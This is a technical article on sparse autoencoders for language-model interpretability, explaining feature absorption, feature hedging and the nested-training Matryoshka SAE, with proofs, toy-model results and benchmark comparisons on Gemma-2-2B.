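# Feature Absorption in Sparse Autoencoders and the Matryoshka SAE

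## Sparse autoencoders and the discovery of feature absorption

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network, usually a large language model, as a sum of a few parts, in the hope that people can interpret each part. Feature absorption occurs when a unit that seems to track a general concept, such as "starts with S", fails to activate on some words that start with S because a more specific unit represents the concept for those words instead. Researchers named this fault in September 2024. Three months later, others proposed a remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several nested dictionaries of parts at once.

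### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list layer by layer. Interpreting activations one neuron at a time is difficult because a single neuron often responds to unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

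The usual explanation is superposition. On this view, a network represents each feature, or concept it tracks, as a direction in activation space rather than as a single neuron. A 500-dimensional space has only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, although an active feature then makes others look slightly active. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, because rarely active features are seldom active together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When features were often active, the network stored only the two most important, but when they were rarely active, it stored more of them in directions that were not at right angles.

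Some researchers now dispute how far superposition explains real networks. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for it. Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. If these results hold up, interpretability depends less on SAEs than their developers supposed. Absorption is still a problem for anyone who uses SAEs, because it comes from the SAE training objective.

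### How an SAE works

An SAE looks for the feature directions by learning to compress and rebuild activations under a constraint. Given an activation vector $a$, its encoder computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

and its decoder rebuilds the input as

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is usually a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one latent, a unit of the SAE's hidden layer. A latent has two sets of weights. Its row in the encoder determines which inputs make it fire, and its column in the decoder is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The design doesn't force the two to match, and absorption depends on their being able to differ.

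In the basic version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

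The width of a trained SAE, also called its dictionary size, is the number of latents it has. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

The loss doesn't directly measure whether the latents match the network's features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. Researchers often judge a latent by reading the text on which it fires most strongly, which can reveal that it fires on the wrong things but not that it fails to fire on the right ones.

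### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues noticed that the latents an SAE learns depend on its width, and named this feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Their SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One fired mainly on letters in such strings, another mainly on digits, and a third on strings that encoded ordinary text. Together, the three seemed to cover what the single latent had. An SAE with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

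This kind of splitting does little harm. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with two latents for words that start with L, one that fires on the capital letter and one on the lowercase. A researcher can find both, see how they differ, and add them together to study the letter in general.

Absorption needs a pair of features in a hierarchy, where the child feature is present only when the parent is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of the feature for the word "short", because "short" starts with S, as do many other words. An SAE that represented both features faithfully would activate two latents on "short". It can get the same reconstruction with one if the decoder direction of the "short" latent includes the "starts with S" direction and the encoder of the "starts with S" latent learns to exclude "short". The sparsity penalty is lower for one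 active latent than for two, so training favors this arrangement, as Chanin and colleagues proved for a simple case.

The resulting latent fires on words that start with S, except *short* and any other words whose own latents have absorbed the "starts with S" direction. It looks much like an ordinary "starts with S" latent, and a reader can't tell from the latent itself which words it misses.

### The first-letter experiments

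*A is for Absorption* appeared in September 2024 and was later an oral paper at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. Its experiments use spelling because anyone can check whether a word starts with S, whereas nobody has a complete list of the inputs on which a "deception" latent should fire.

Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, to give the first letter of a new word after a few worked examples, such as "tartan" starting with T. The model does this well. They recorded its activations at the new word and passed them through Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on the same model.

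For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each learn from labelled examples one direction in the activations that separates cases with some property from those without it. If a probe can detect that a word starts with S, that information lies along a direction in the activations that an SAE could in principle have found. For each letter, the researchers then picked the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They scored both the probe and the latent by F1, which combines precision (the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it catches).

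No SAE performed as well as the probes. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision but low recall, which rarely fired on the wrong word but missed many right ones. Latents in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have high recall but low precision. On average, the best scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

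One SAE at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, illustrates how recall is lost. Its latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" detector and has an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt full of S words, it fires on every one except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires there instead.

The switch from latent 6510 to latent 1085 would prove little if latent 1085 represented only the meaning of "short". Chanin and colleagues tested this by ablating one latent at a time, setting its activation to zero and measuring how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 had a large effect, far larger than ablating any other latent. Yet its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Latent 6510's similarity is about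 five times as high. Latent 1085 compensates by firing about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activations.

The researchers then removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, and the effect disappeared. The model had been relying on the "starts with S" component inside the "short" latent. This is good evidence that the fault lies in the SAE and not in the model, which represents and uses the first letter of "short".

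In a further experiment, the researchers tried to change the model's answer by switching off the SAE latent for a word's true first letter and switching on the latent for another letter at its usual strength. In the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this shifted the model substantially towards the new letter on average, but its answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, though the experiment did not isolate it as the cause.

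### Measuring absorption

To measure how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. It uses k-sparse probes, which are linear probes restricted to the $k$ most useful latents. They calculate the rate for each letter as follows.

1. Train k-sparse probes with $k$ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. As long as one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, count it among the letter's main latents. This keeps harmless splitting, such as capital and lowercase L, from passing for absorption.
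2. Collect the words that the ordinary linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random 200.
3. For each of these words, estimate the effect of ablating each latent, and find the latent whose removal hurts the correct answer most.
4. Count the word as absorbed if that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
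5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the linear probe classified correctly.

The researchers set the thresholds by looking at cases, but they report that the exact values matter little. In the L example, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01, so any cut-off from 0.01 to 0.05 would separate the second latent from the later ones. An ablation gap between 0.5 and 3.0 should work as well as 1.0, because a typical absorbing latent has an effect above 6 while every other latent stays well below 0.5.

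Absorption turned up in every SAE they tested. These included the Gemma Scope collection and SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, some with an L1 penalty and some with TopK. The rate rose with width and with sparsity. It showed no clear trend across layers and varied widely between letters. The link with width weakens the hope that larger dictionaries would give cleaner features, since a wider SAE has more room for latents as specific as "short".

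*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applied the same kind of probe test to other SAEs and again found that absorption grew with width and sparsity. It also found some very sparse SAEs whose main latents fired on only 9 to 70% of a letter's words, even though no other latent had absorbed the rest, because these SAEs had no latent that represented the letter. Low recall is therefore not enough to show absorption, and the test also has to find the latent that carries the missing direction.

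Most of the original metric's limits lower its estimate of absorption. It requires the main latents to be completely inactive, so it misses partial absorption, in which they still fire but only weakly. It requires one dominant absorbing latent, so it misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information from the word's position to the position where it will give its answer, and ablating latents at the word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues expected absorption to continue in the later layers but could not show this with their metric. They called their rate a conservative baseline and probably an underestimate.

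Later work supports them on partial absorption. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, revised the metric after manual inspection found absorption that the original missed. The revised metric covers partial absorption and absorption by several latents together. It also replaces ablation with a direct measure of how much each latent contributes along the probe direction. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) points out that this measure is more consistent across layers. However, it gives weaker evidence about cause, because a latent can contribute to a direction without the model using that contribution. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports partial absorption separately, as the absorption fraction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) calls it "soft" absorption and found that the parent's latent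 tends to fire more weakly as the child's fires more strongly.

The narrowness of the task is harder to fix. First letters are easy to check, but they are a small and unusual part of what a language model represents, and an absorption rate measured on them may not hold for features such as emotions or legal topics. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts. A low absorption rate also does not make an SAE good in general, because the metric measures only one specific failure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench's metrics, left absorption out for that reason.

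### Why silent exceptions matter

Absorption is a concern for latents that people would use as detectors, though it does no damage when a spelling latent misses "short". Suppose a developer finds a latent that fires whenever a model writes something deceptive in the available examples, and builds a monitor around it. If a more specific latent has absorbed "deception" in, say, one kind of financial advice, the monitor will miss deception in that kind of advice. A probe and a word list can expose such gaps for first letters, but there is often no comparable list for deception or bias. Collecting more examples of the latent firing correctly doesn't reveal the gap.

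Absorption also complicates the study of circuits, in which researchers explain part of a model's behaviour by how a few latents work together. A spelling circuit should need one latent for each letter, or a few where the letter has split. With absorption, it also needs the "short" latent and every other latent that has absorbed a letter's direction. Chanin and colleagues warn that the total may be much larger than expected.

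"A is for Absorption" concludes that adjusting an SAE's width or sparsity would not solve feature absorption. A denser SAE absorbs less, but its latents become less precise. The paper suggests several remedies to try, including methods that build hierarchy into the SAE's training. It also notes that absorption is easy to produce in toy models, where researchers know every feature in advance and can use them to check a proposed fix.

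## What theory and toy models show about absorption and nested training

### Why absorption lowers the training loss

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in the simplest case with a hierarchy, which has one parent feature $f_1$ and one child feature $f_2$. The two features have orthogonal directions of length 1. The child never occurs without the parent, so an input contains $f_1$ alone (with probability $p_{10}$), $f_1 + f_2$ (with probability $p_{11}$) or neither. Two latents represent the pair, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption.

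| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child's latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$ each latent matches one feature, and at $\delta = 1$ absorption is complete. If the input is $f_1$ alone, the parent's latent fires at 1 and the child's stays at 0, whatever the value of $\delta$. If the input is $f_1 + f_2$, the parent's latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child's at 1, which gives the reconstruction

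$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The $\delta$ terms cancel, so reconstruction is perfect at every degree of absorption and only the sparsity penalty can favour one degree over another. The expected sparsity cost, meaning the average total activation of the two latents, is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

The loss falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, it drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Training to reduce the loss therefore pushes $\delta$ all the way to 1 here.

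The proof covers one family of weights under an L1 penalty, and it doesn't rule out a better arrangement outside that family. It also overstates how much absorption reduces the penalty. As $\delta$ rises to 1, the decoder column of the child's latent grows from length 1 to about 1.41, whereas SAE training usually fixes the length of these columns or penalises longer ones. If the length stays at 1, the child's latent has to fire at 1.41 to compensate, and the L1 penalty with full absorption is about 0.27, which is still lower than the 0.30 without absorption.

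Later theory reaches the same conclusion with fewer assumptions about the weights. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that any optimal solution under an L1 penalty must meet, including that no latent turns on only while another is active. A child feature appears only with its parent, so a latent that faithfully tracked it would break this condition, and the faithful solution can't be optimal. Dorrell's analysis is idealised in another way, because it uses the best activations for each input without requiring an encoder to compute them. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links hierarchies to partial minima, where training can settle. In its example, one latent captures border collies and another responds to the remaining three dog breeds.

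TopK training encourages absorption for a similar reason. Absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent, which can reduce the reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in toy TopK SAEs.

### Absorption in trained toy models

A proof about the loss doesn't guarantee that training will find the absorbed solution. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (Chanin, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does, using artificial activations built from four features at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly.

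The researchers then let one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one, which gives the probabilities of 0.05 and 0.20 used above. The SAE absorbed the parent completely. On inputs with both features, the parent's latent did not fire and the child's fired at 1.42, close to the 1.41 predicted by the fixed-length calculation. The two independent features each kept a clean latent.

Less tidy data produced partial absorption. When the parent's strength varied from input to input, its latent fired at 0.20 on an input where both features had strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. An absorbing latent adds parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the SAE corrects the mixture by weakly activating the parent's latent. Absorption also occurred when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time. It was partial under a weak sparsity penalty, but under a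 stronger one the parent's latent again did not fire when both features were present.

Absorption requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ, so a simple remedy is to tie the weights, which forces the directions to be the same. Tied SAEs learned the true features in these toy models, even with ten features in nine dimensions. But *Broken Latents* (Chanin and Till, 2024) reports that tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still mixed features in ways that resembled absorption, so success in a toy model is weak evidence that a remedy will work on a language model.

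### The Matryoshka SAE

On 14 December 2024 Noa Nabeshima published another remedy, which changed the training loss and left the encoder and decoder free to differ. Nabeshima called it the Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls. A week later Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda published the same idea, which they had developed independently, under the same name. The two projects led to a joint paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025).

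Nested training had precedents outside interpretability. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams introduced nested dropout in 2014. It randomly cuts off the later units of a representation during training, so that the earlier units learn to carry the most important information. Matryoshka representation learning, introduced by Kusupati and colleagues in 2022, trains a vector so that its first entries also work on their own. Nabeshima credited both methods, and the name "Matryoshka" comes from the second.

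A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as a standard SAE. Its designers choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of prefix lengths, the longest of which is the full width. A prefix of length $m$ consists of the first $m$ latents, and each prefix has to reconstruct the input alone. Training minimises the sum of their errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| a - \left(W_{dec}^{1:m} f_{1:m} + b_{dec}\right) \right\|^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{aux}.$$

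Here $f_{1:m}$ holds the activations of the first $m$ latents and $W_{dec}^{1:m}$ their decoder columns. The last term is a standard addition that discourages latents from becoming permanently inactive. In versions with an L1 penalty, each prefix also has its own penalty. The first latents contribute to every term of the sum, while the last ones contribute only to the term for the full SAE. The loss therefore favours placing general features, which help with many inputs, among the first latents.

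To see why this resists absorption, suppose a prefix contains the parent's latent but not the child's, and the input is $f_1 + f_2$. If the parent's latent doesn't fire, the prefix reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the latent fires at 1, the error is 1. The full SAE can reconstruct the input perfectly either way, so keeping the parent's latent off adds 1 to the total error and reduces only the sparsity penalty. With the weights from the proof and an L1 penalty on both terms, keeping it off would lower the total loss only if the coefficient $\lambda$ were above 0.5. Chanin and colleagues used 0.00003 in their main toy model.

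### Random and fixed prefixes

Nabeshima used ten prefixes in each training batch. One was the whole SAE, and the lengths of the other nine were sampled from a distribution that favours short prefixes. Nabeshima also re-sorted the latents at every batch, putting those that contributed most to the reconstruction first, but later doubted that this helped.

For their SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues fixed five prefixes in advance, with 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, because fixed prefixes had done slightly better in their tests. They replaced the sparsity penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch, $K$ per input on average, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a constant threshold replaces the batch rule, so the latents active on one input no longer depend on the rest of the batch. Both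 versions took about 50% longer to train than a standard SAE.

Neither version prevents absorption in every pair of features. If the latents for a parent and its child both lie between the same two cut-offs, every prefix contains either both or neither, and the incentive to absorb is the same as in a standard SAE. With the five fixed prefixes, this could affect many pairs, since more than half of the latents come after the fourth cut-off. Random cut-offs can fall anywhere but rarely separate two neighbouring latents. Nabeshima suspected that absorption could persist for this reason when the child and the parent without the child are about equally common.

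The parent's latent also has to come before the child's. The loss falls most when the early latents represent the features that account for the most squared error, so a strong child can come before its parent. A parent with strength 2 that appears in 30% of inputs accounts for an expected squared error of $0.3 \times 2^2 = 1.2$, while a child with strength 10 that appears in 15% accounts for 15. The child's latent may then be placed near the front and absorb the parent's direction before the parent has its own latent. It is unknown whether language models contain many such pairs.

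### A test on a tree of features

Bussmann and colleagues tested nested training on artificial data in which the features form a tree. Each feature could appear only if its parent was present, and then only with a set probability. They trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with as many latents as features. The Matryoshka SAE used Nabeshima's random prefixes.

In the standard SAE, the latents for parent features did not fire when their child features were present. In the Matryoshka SAE they kept firing, and its decoder directions closely matched the true features. However, the conditions were favourable, because the SAE had the correct number of latents and was trained towards the correct L0 (about 1.23 active features per input), and nobody knows either number for a language model.

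Nabeshima reported that in the first version of this test, the Matryoshka SAE learned the true features on most runs but not all. In the failed runs, usually one latent got stuck in a bad state. Even in good runs, parents' decoder directions leaned slightly towards their children's, and children's directions leaned slightly away from their siblings'. This mixing remained when Nabeshima included every possible prefix in every batch, so random sampling of prefixes could not be the whole explanation.

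Nabeshima suggested that the prefixes caused the parent's latent to lean towards its children. A prefix that has the parent's latent but not the child's can reconstruct part of the child's direction only if the parent's latent leans towards the child. When a child's own latent is available, it can cancel the parent latent's unwanted contribution in the directions of the other children.

### Feature hedging

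Chanin replied to Nabeshima with a simpler experiment, using one parent, two children and a Matryoshka SAE whose only short prefix held a single latent, and found the same mixing. Chanin then trained a standard SAE with one latent on the same data. It too learned the parent with a weaker component of each child, although nested training relies on a narrow SAE learning the parent without the children mixed in.

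*Broken Latents*, which followed at the end of December, found the same problem in tied SAEs with five latents for 20 features. With independent features, the SAE cleanly recovered the five that mattered most for reconstruction. When two of those five could appear only with a sixth feature, each of their latents also learned part of the sixth. Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Adrià Garriga-Alonso later called this mixing "feature hedging" and explained its cause in *Feature Hedging*. An SAE with too few latents can't reconstruct every feature, and squared error is lower when a latent captures two related features imperfectly than when it captures one exactly.

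Their one-latent case is small enough to work by hand. Let $f_1$ appear alone with probability 0.3 and together with its child $f_2$ with probability 0.1. The SAE has a single latent that uses the same direction to encode and decode, tilted by an angle $\theta$ from the parent towards the child. The expected squared error is

$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

A latent that points exactly at the parent ($\theta = 0$) has an error of 0.10, all of it from inputs where the child is missing from the reconstruction. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when the latent is tilted by about 17 degrees and matches neither feature. The tilt raises the error on the parent alone from 0 to 0.08, but lowers the error on the pair from 1 to 0.45.

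A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent hedging in a hierarchy, because the child never appears without the parent, so a parent latent that includes some of the child fires no more often than a clean one. Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. If two features tend to appear together, a latent for one takes in some of the other, although a strong enough penalty can stop this. If they tend to appear apart, the latent takes in a negative amount of the other. In both cases, a second latent let the SAE recover the features exactly. With a parent and child, however, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption, so neither a narrow nor a wide SAE gives a clean result.

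### Balancing hedging against absorption

The short prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE act as narrow SAEs, so they hedge. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso concluded that nested training reduces absorption at the expense of more hedging. They also noticed that the two faults have opposite effects on the parent's encoder. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the encoder, because the short prefix has no other way to represent the child, whereas absorption subtracts some of that direction, which keeps the parent's latent from firing when the child is present.

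The two pushes might therefore cancel if the prefixes had the right weights in the loss. Bussmann and colleagues had already treated these weights as a way to move between a Matryoshka SAE and a standard one, and chose to make them equal. *Feature Hedging* proposes the balance Matryoshka SAE, which multiplies each prefix's loss by its own coefficient $\beta$. Setting the coefficients of the shorter prefixes to 0 gives a standard SAE, and setting every coefficient to 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE.

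The researchers tried this on a parent feature that appeared in 25% of inputs and three child features that each appeared in 15% of those inputs. The only short prefix held one latent. With $\beta = 0$ the SAE absorbed, and it hedged when the short prefix alone determined the parent's latent. At $\beta = 0.25$ the two effects nearly cancelled and the latents almost matched the true features. The researchers started training from the correct solution to make the comparison easy to read, so the experiment shows that a good weight can keep an SAE near the right answer, but not that training would reach it from a random start.

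The balance was also easier to find because all three children occurred at equal rates. When the researchers changed the rates to 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, no single weight suited every child. The best weight they found, 0.17, left the parent's latent leaning slightly towards the most common child and slightly away from the rarest. They suggested that giving each latent its own weight might do better, but left this to future work.

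### What counts as the right answer

Nabeshima doubted that the tilt was clearly a mistake. Suppose a parent has two children that never appear together, and each is present in 40% of the parent's cases. The SAE then receives the parent with the first child, the parent with the second, or the parent alone, and these three kinds of input point in broadly similar directions. One reasonable description uses a general latent that fires on all three and points somewhere between them, plus a specific latent for each. The general latent would lean towards the children, just as a hedged one does. Nabeshima thought researchers had no good account of how an SAE should behave in such cases.

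Chanin answered that an SAE should learn the true features, at least in toy settings where they are known. If it fails on simple data without superposition, there is little reason to trust its results on a language model. This standard is fair for a toy model, whose designer chose the features, but harder to apply to a real network. Nabeshima's three kinds of input would produce the same activations if the network stored three separate concepts and no parent, so researchers can't tell from the activations alone which description is right.

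Chanin's standard also calls for toy models that resemble real networks more closely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built one in *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, some features tend to appear together, and on average 34 are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. No SAE recovered the features perfectly. The latents of Matryoshka SAEs came closest, both in direction and in when they fired, even though these SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly.

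*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much worse result on different artificial data, with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and 20 features active at once. Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs (JumpReLU SAEs learn a firing threshold for each latent) explained 67 to 73% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test, so the task was possible. Nesting didn't prevent the failure, but it probably didn't cause it either, because the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs failed in the same way without it.

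## The developers' tests on language models

### A small model of children's stories

Nabeshima tested nested training on a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple English children's stories. Nabeshima first trained standard SAEs with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents to see how latents change with width.

The 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words. It fired on "she", "her" and "girl", on names such as Lily and Sue, and on rarer words such as "queen" and "aunt". The closest latent in the 1,000-latent SAE was similar but often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. In wider SAEs, many latents for particular names replaced the general one. The latents' activations alone no longer showed that the model treats those names as female.

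Nabeshima then trained a Matryoshka SAE and a standard SAE, each with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 30, and looked in each for the latent that best matched the original. The best match in the Matryoshka SAE had activations with a correlation of 0.98 with the original's. The best match in the standard SAE fired only on variants of "she". The Matryoshka SAE also had separate latents for Lily and Sue, so it represented both the parent feature and its children.

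This example was hand-picked, but a broader comparison gave a similar result. Nabeshima matched every latent in the narrow SAEs to its most correlated latent in each wide SAE and averaged the correlations. For the narrower SAEs, the Matryoshka average was higher at all but two places in the model, both near its input. However, the comparison assumes that a narrow SAE's latents are correct, and narrow SAEs hedge, so a Matryoshka SAE could score well partly by reproducing the same mixed latents. Nabeshima also found apparent cases of absorption in the Matryoshka SAEs, but fewer than in the standard ones.

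### Why reconstruction gets worse

At the same L0, the Matryoshka SAEs often reconstructed the activations only about as well as a standard SAE 0.4 times their size. Removing absorption causes some loss of this kind, because an SAE with absorption uses one fewer active latent each time a parent and its child occur together. Suppose 40 latents are active on an input and ten of them are parents that fire alongside their children. An SAE that had absorbed those ten parents could activate ten latents for other features instead and reconstruct more of the input.

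Comparisons at equal L0 therefore favour SAEs that absorb. However, worse reconstruction does not prove that absorption has gone, because nested training also worsens reconstruction by requiring the early latents to work in the short prefixes as well as in the full SAE.

### Absorption on Gemma-2-2B

Bussmann and colleagues ran a larger test on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained five Matryoshka SAEs, each with 65,536 latents, at L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, using 500 million tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text. They compared these with six other designs (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-annealing) trained on the same data in the same order. BatchTopK is the most informative comparison because it used the same sparsity rule as the Matryoshka SAEs but not their nested loss.

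At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. The researchers also fed the reconstructions back into Gemma and measured how well it predicted the next token. At higher L0s, the two designs did about equally well on this test, which the researchers took as a sign that Matryoshka latents capture more of what the model uses.

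The rate of 0.49 does not mean that the main latents were silent on half the words. The paper used the *SAEBench* version of the metric, which gives each word a score between 0 and 1. For a word that the probe classifies correctly, let $M$ be the amount that the letter's main latents contribute along the probe direction, and $A$ the amount that other latents contribute. If $M$ is smaller than the activation's own component in that direction, the score is

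$$\frac{A}{A+M},$$

and otherwise it is 0. A word scores 0.25 if the main latents contribute 3 and the others 1. The absorption rate is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

With the default settings listed in *SAEBench*, $A$ includes all other active latents that point even slightly along the probe direction. Some of the score may therefore come from incidental overlap. The same rule applies to every design, so the tenfold gap is more trustworthy than either score alone.

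Bussmann and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on spelling. Absorption copies a parent's direction into the decoder columns of its children, so the columns of an SAE with much absorption should share components. To look for these, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of the first. The meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents, with about four active at a time. For SAEs with 36,864 latents, it explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK columns and 42% in the Matryoshka columns. Reduced absorption would produce this difference, but so would a reduced tendency to merge independent features that happen to occur together, such as "red" and "triangle", and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

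### Removing concepts

A practical use for an SAE is to remove one concept from a model's activations and leave the others intact. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests of this ability.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In one version, the researchers train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They find the SAE latents that contribute most to a separate gender probe, set them to zero, and test the classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

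$$S_{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}},$$

where $A_{base}$ and $A_{abl}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after the removal, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If the removal raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the direct classifier reaches 90%, the score is 0.5. A high score requires a few latents to hold most of the gender information and little of the information about profession.

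Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. The researchers train one probe for each of several classes, such as dentist, attorney and architect. They then remove the latents most relevant to one class and measure how far each probe's accuracy falls. Removing the "dentist" latents should lower the dentist probe's accuracy without affecting the attorney probe's. The score is the average fall for the targeted class minus the average fall for the others.

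Matryoshka SAEs beat all six rivals on both tests, but later work casts doubt on the tests. Karvonen and colleagues had checked that both scores rose on average during training runs of about 200 million tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* followed two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. With ten removed, a more usual number, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. On artificial data with known features, SCR with many latents removed gave higher scores to worse SAEs. The paper concluded that researchers should not use either test to evaluate SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs' lead on these tests is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, though there may be one.

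### From mixed results to a clear lead in probing

Sparse probing measures whether single latents match known concepts. Bussmann and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or an author's profession. For each task, they picked the most relevant latent and trained a simple classifier on its activation alone. An absorbed parent should score badly because its latent misses some of the cases. The Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0 and scored best of any design at the lower L0s.

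Three months earlier, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) had reported only "mixed results" on probing in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, and they listed the lack of improvement among their main negative findings. The experiments differed in several ways.

| | December 2024 post | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | 8 | 12 |
| Width | 36,864 | 65,536 |
| Matryoshka SAEs | One, with an L0 of 32 | Five, with L0s from 20 to 320 |
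| Rival designs | BatchTopK | Six, including BatchTopK |
| Absorption rate, Matryoshka | About 0.03 | 0.05 at an L0 of 40 |
| Absorption rate, BatchTopK | About 0.29 | 0.49 at an L0 of 40 |
| Sparse probing | No clear advantage | Ahead of BatchTopK at every L0 |

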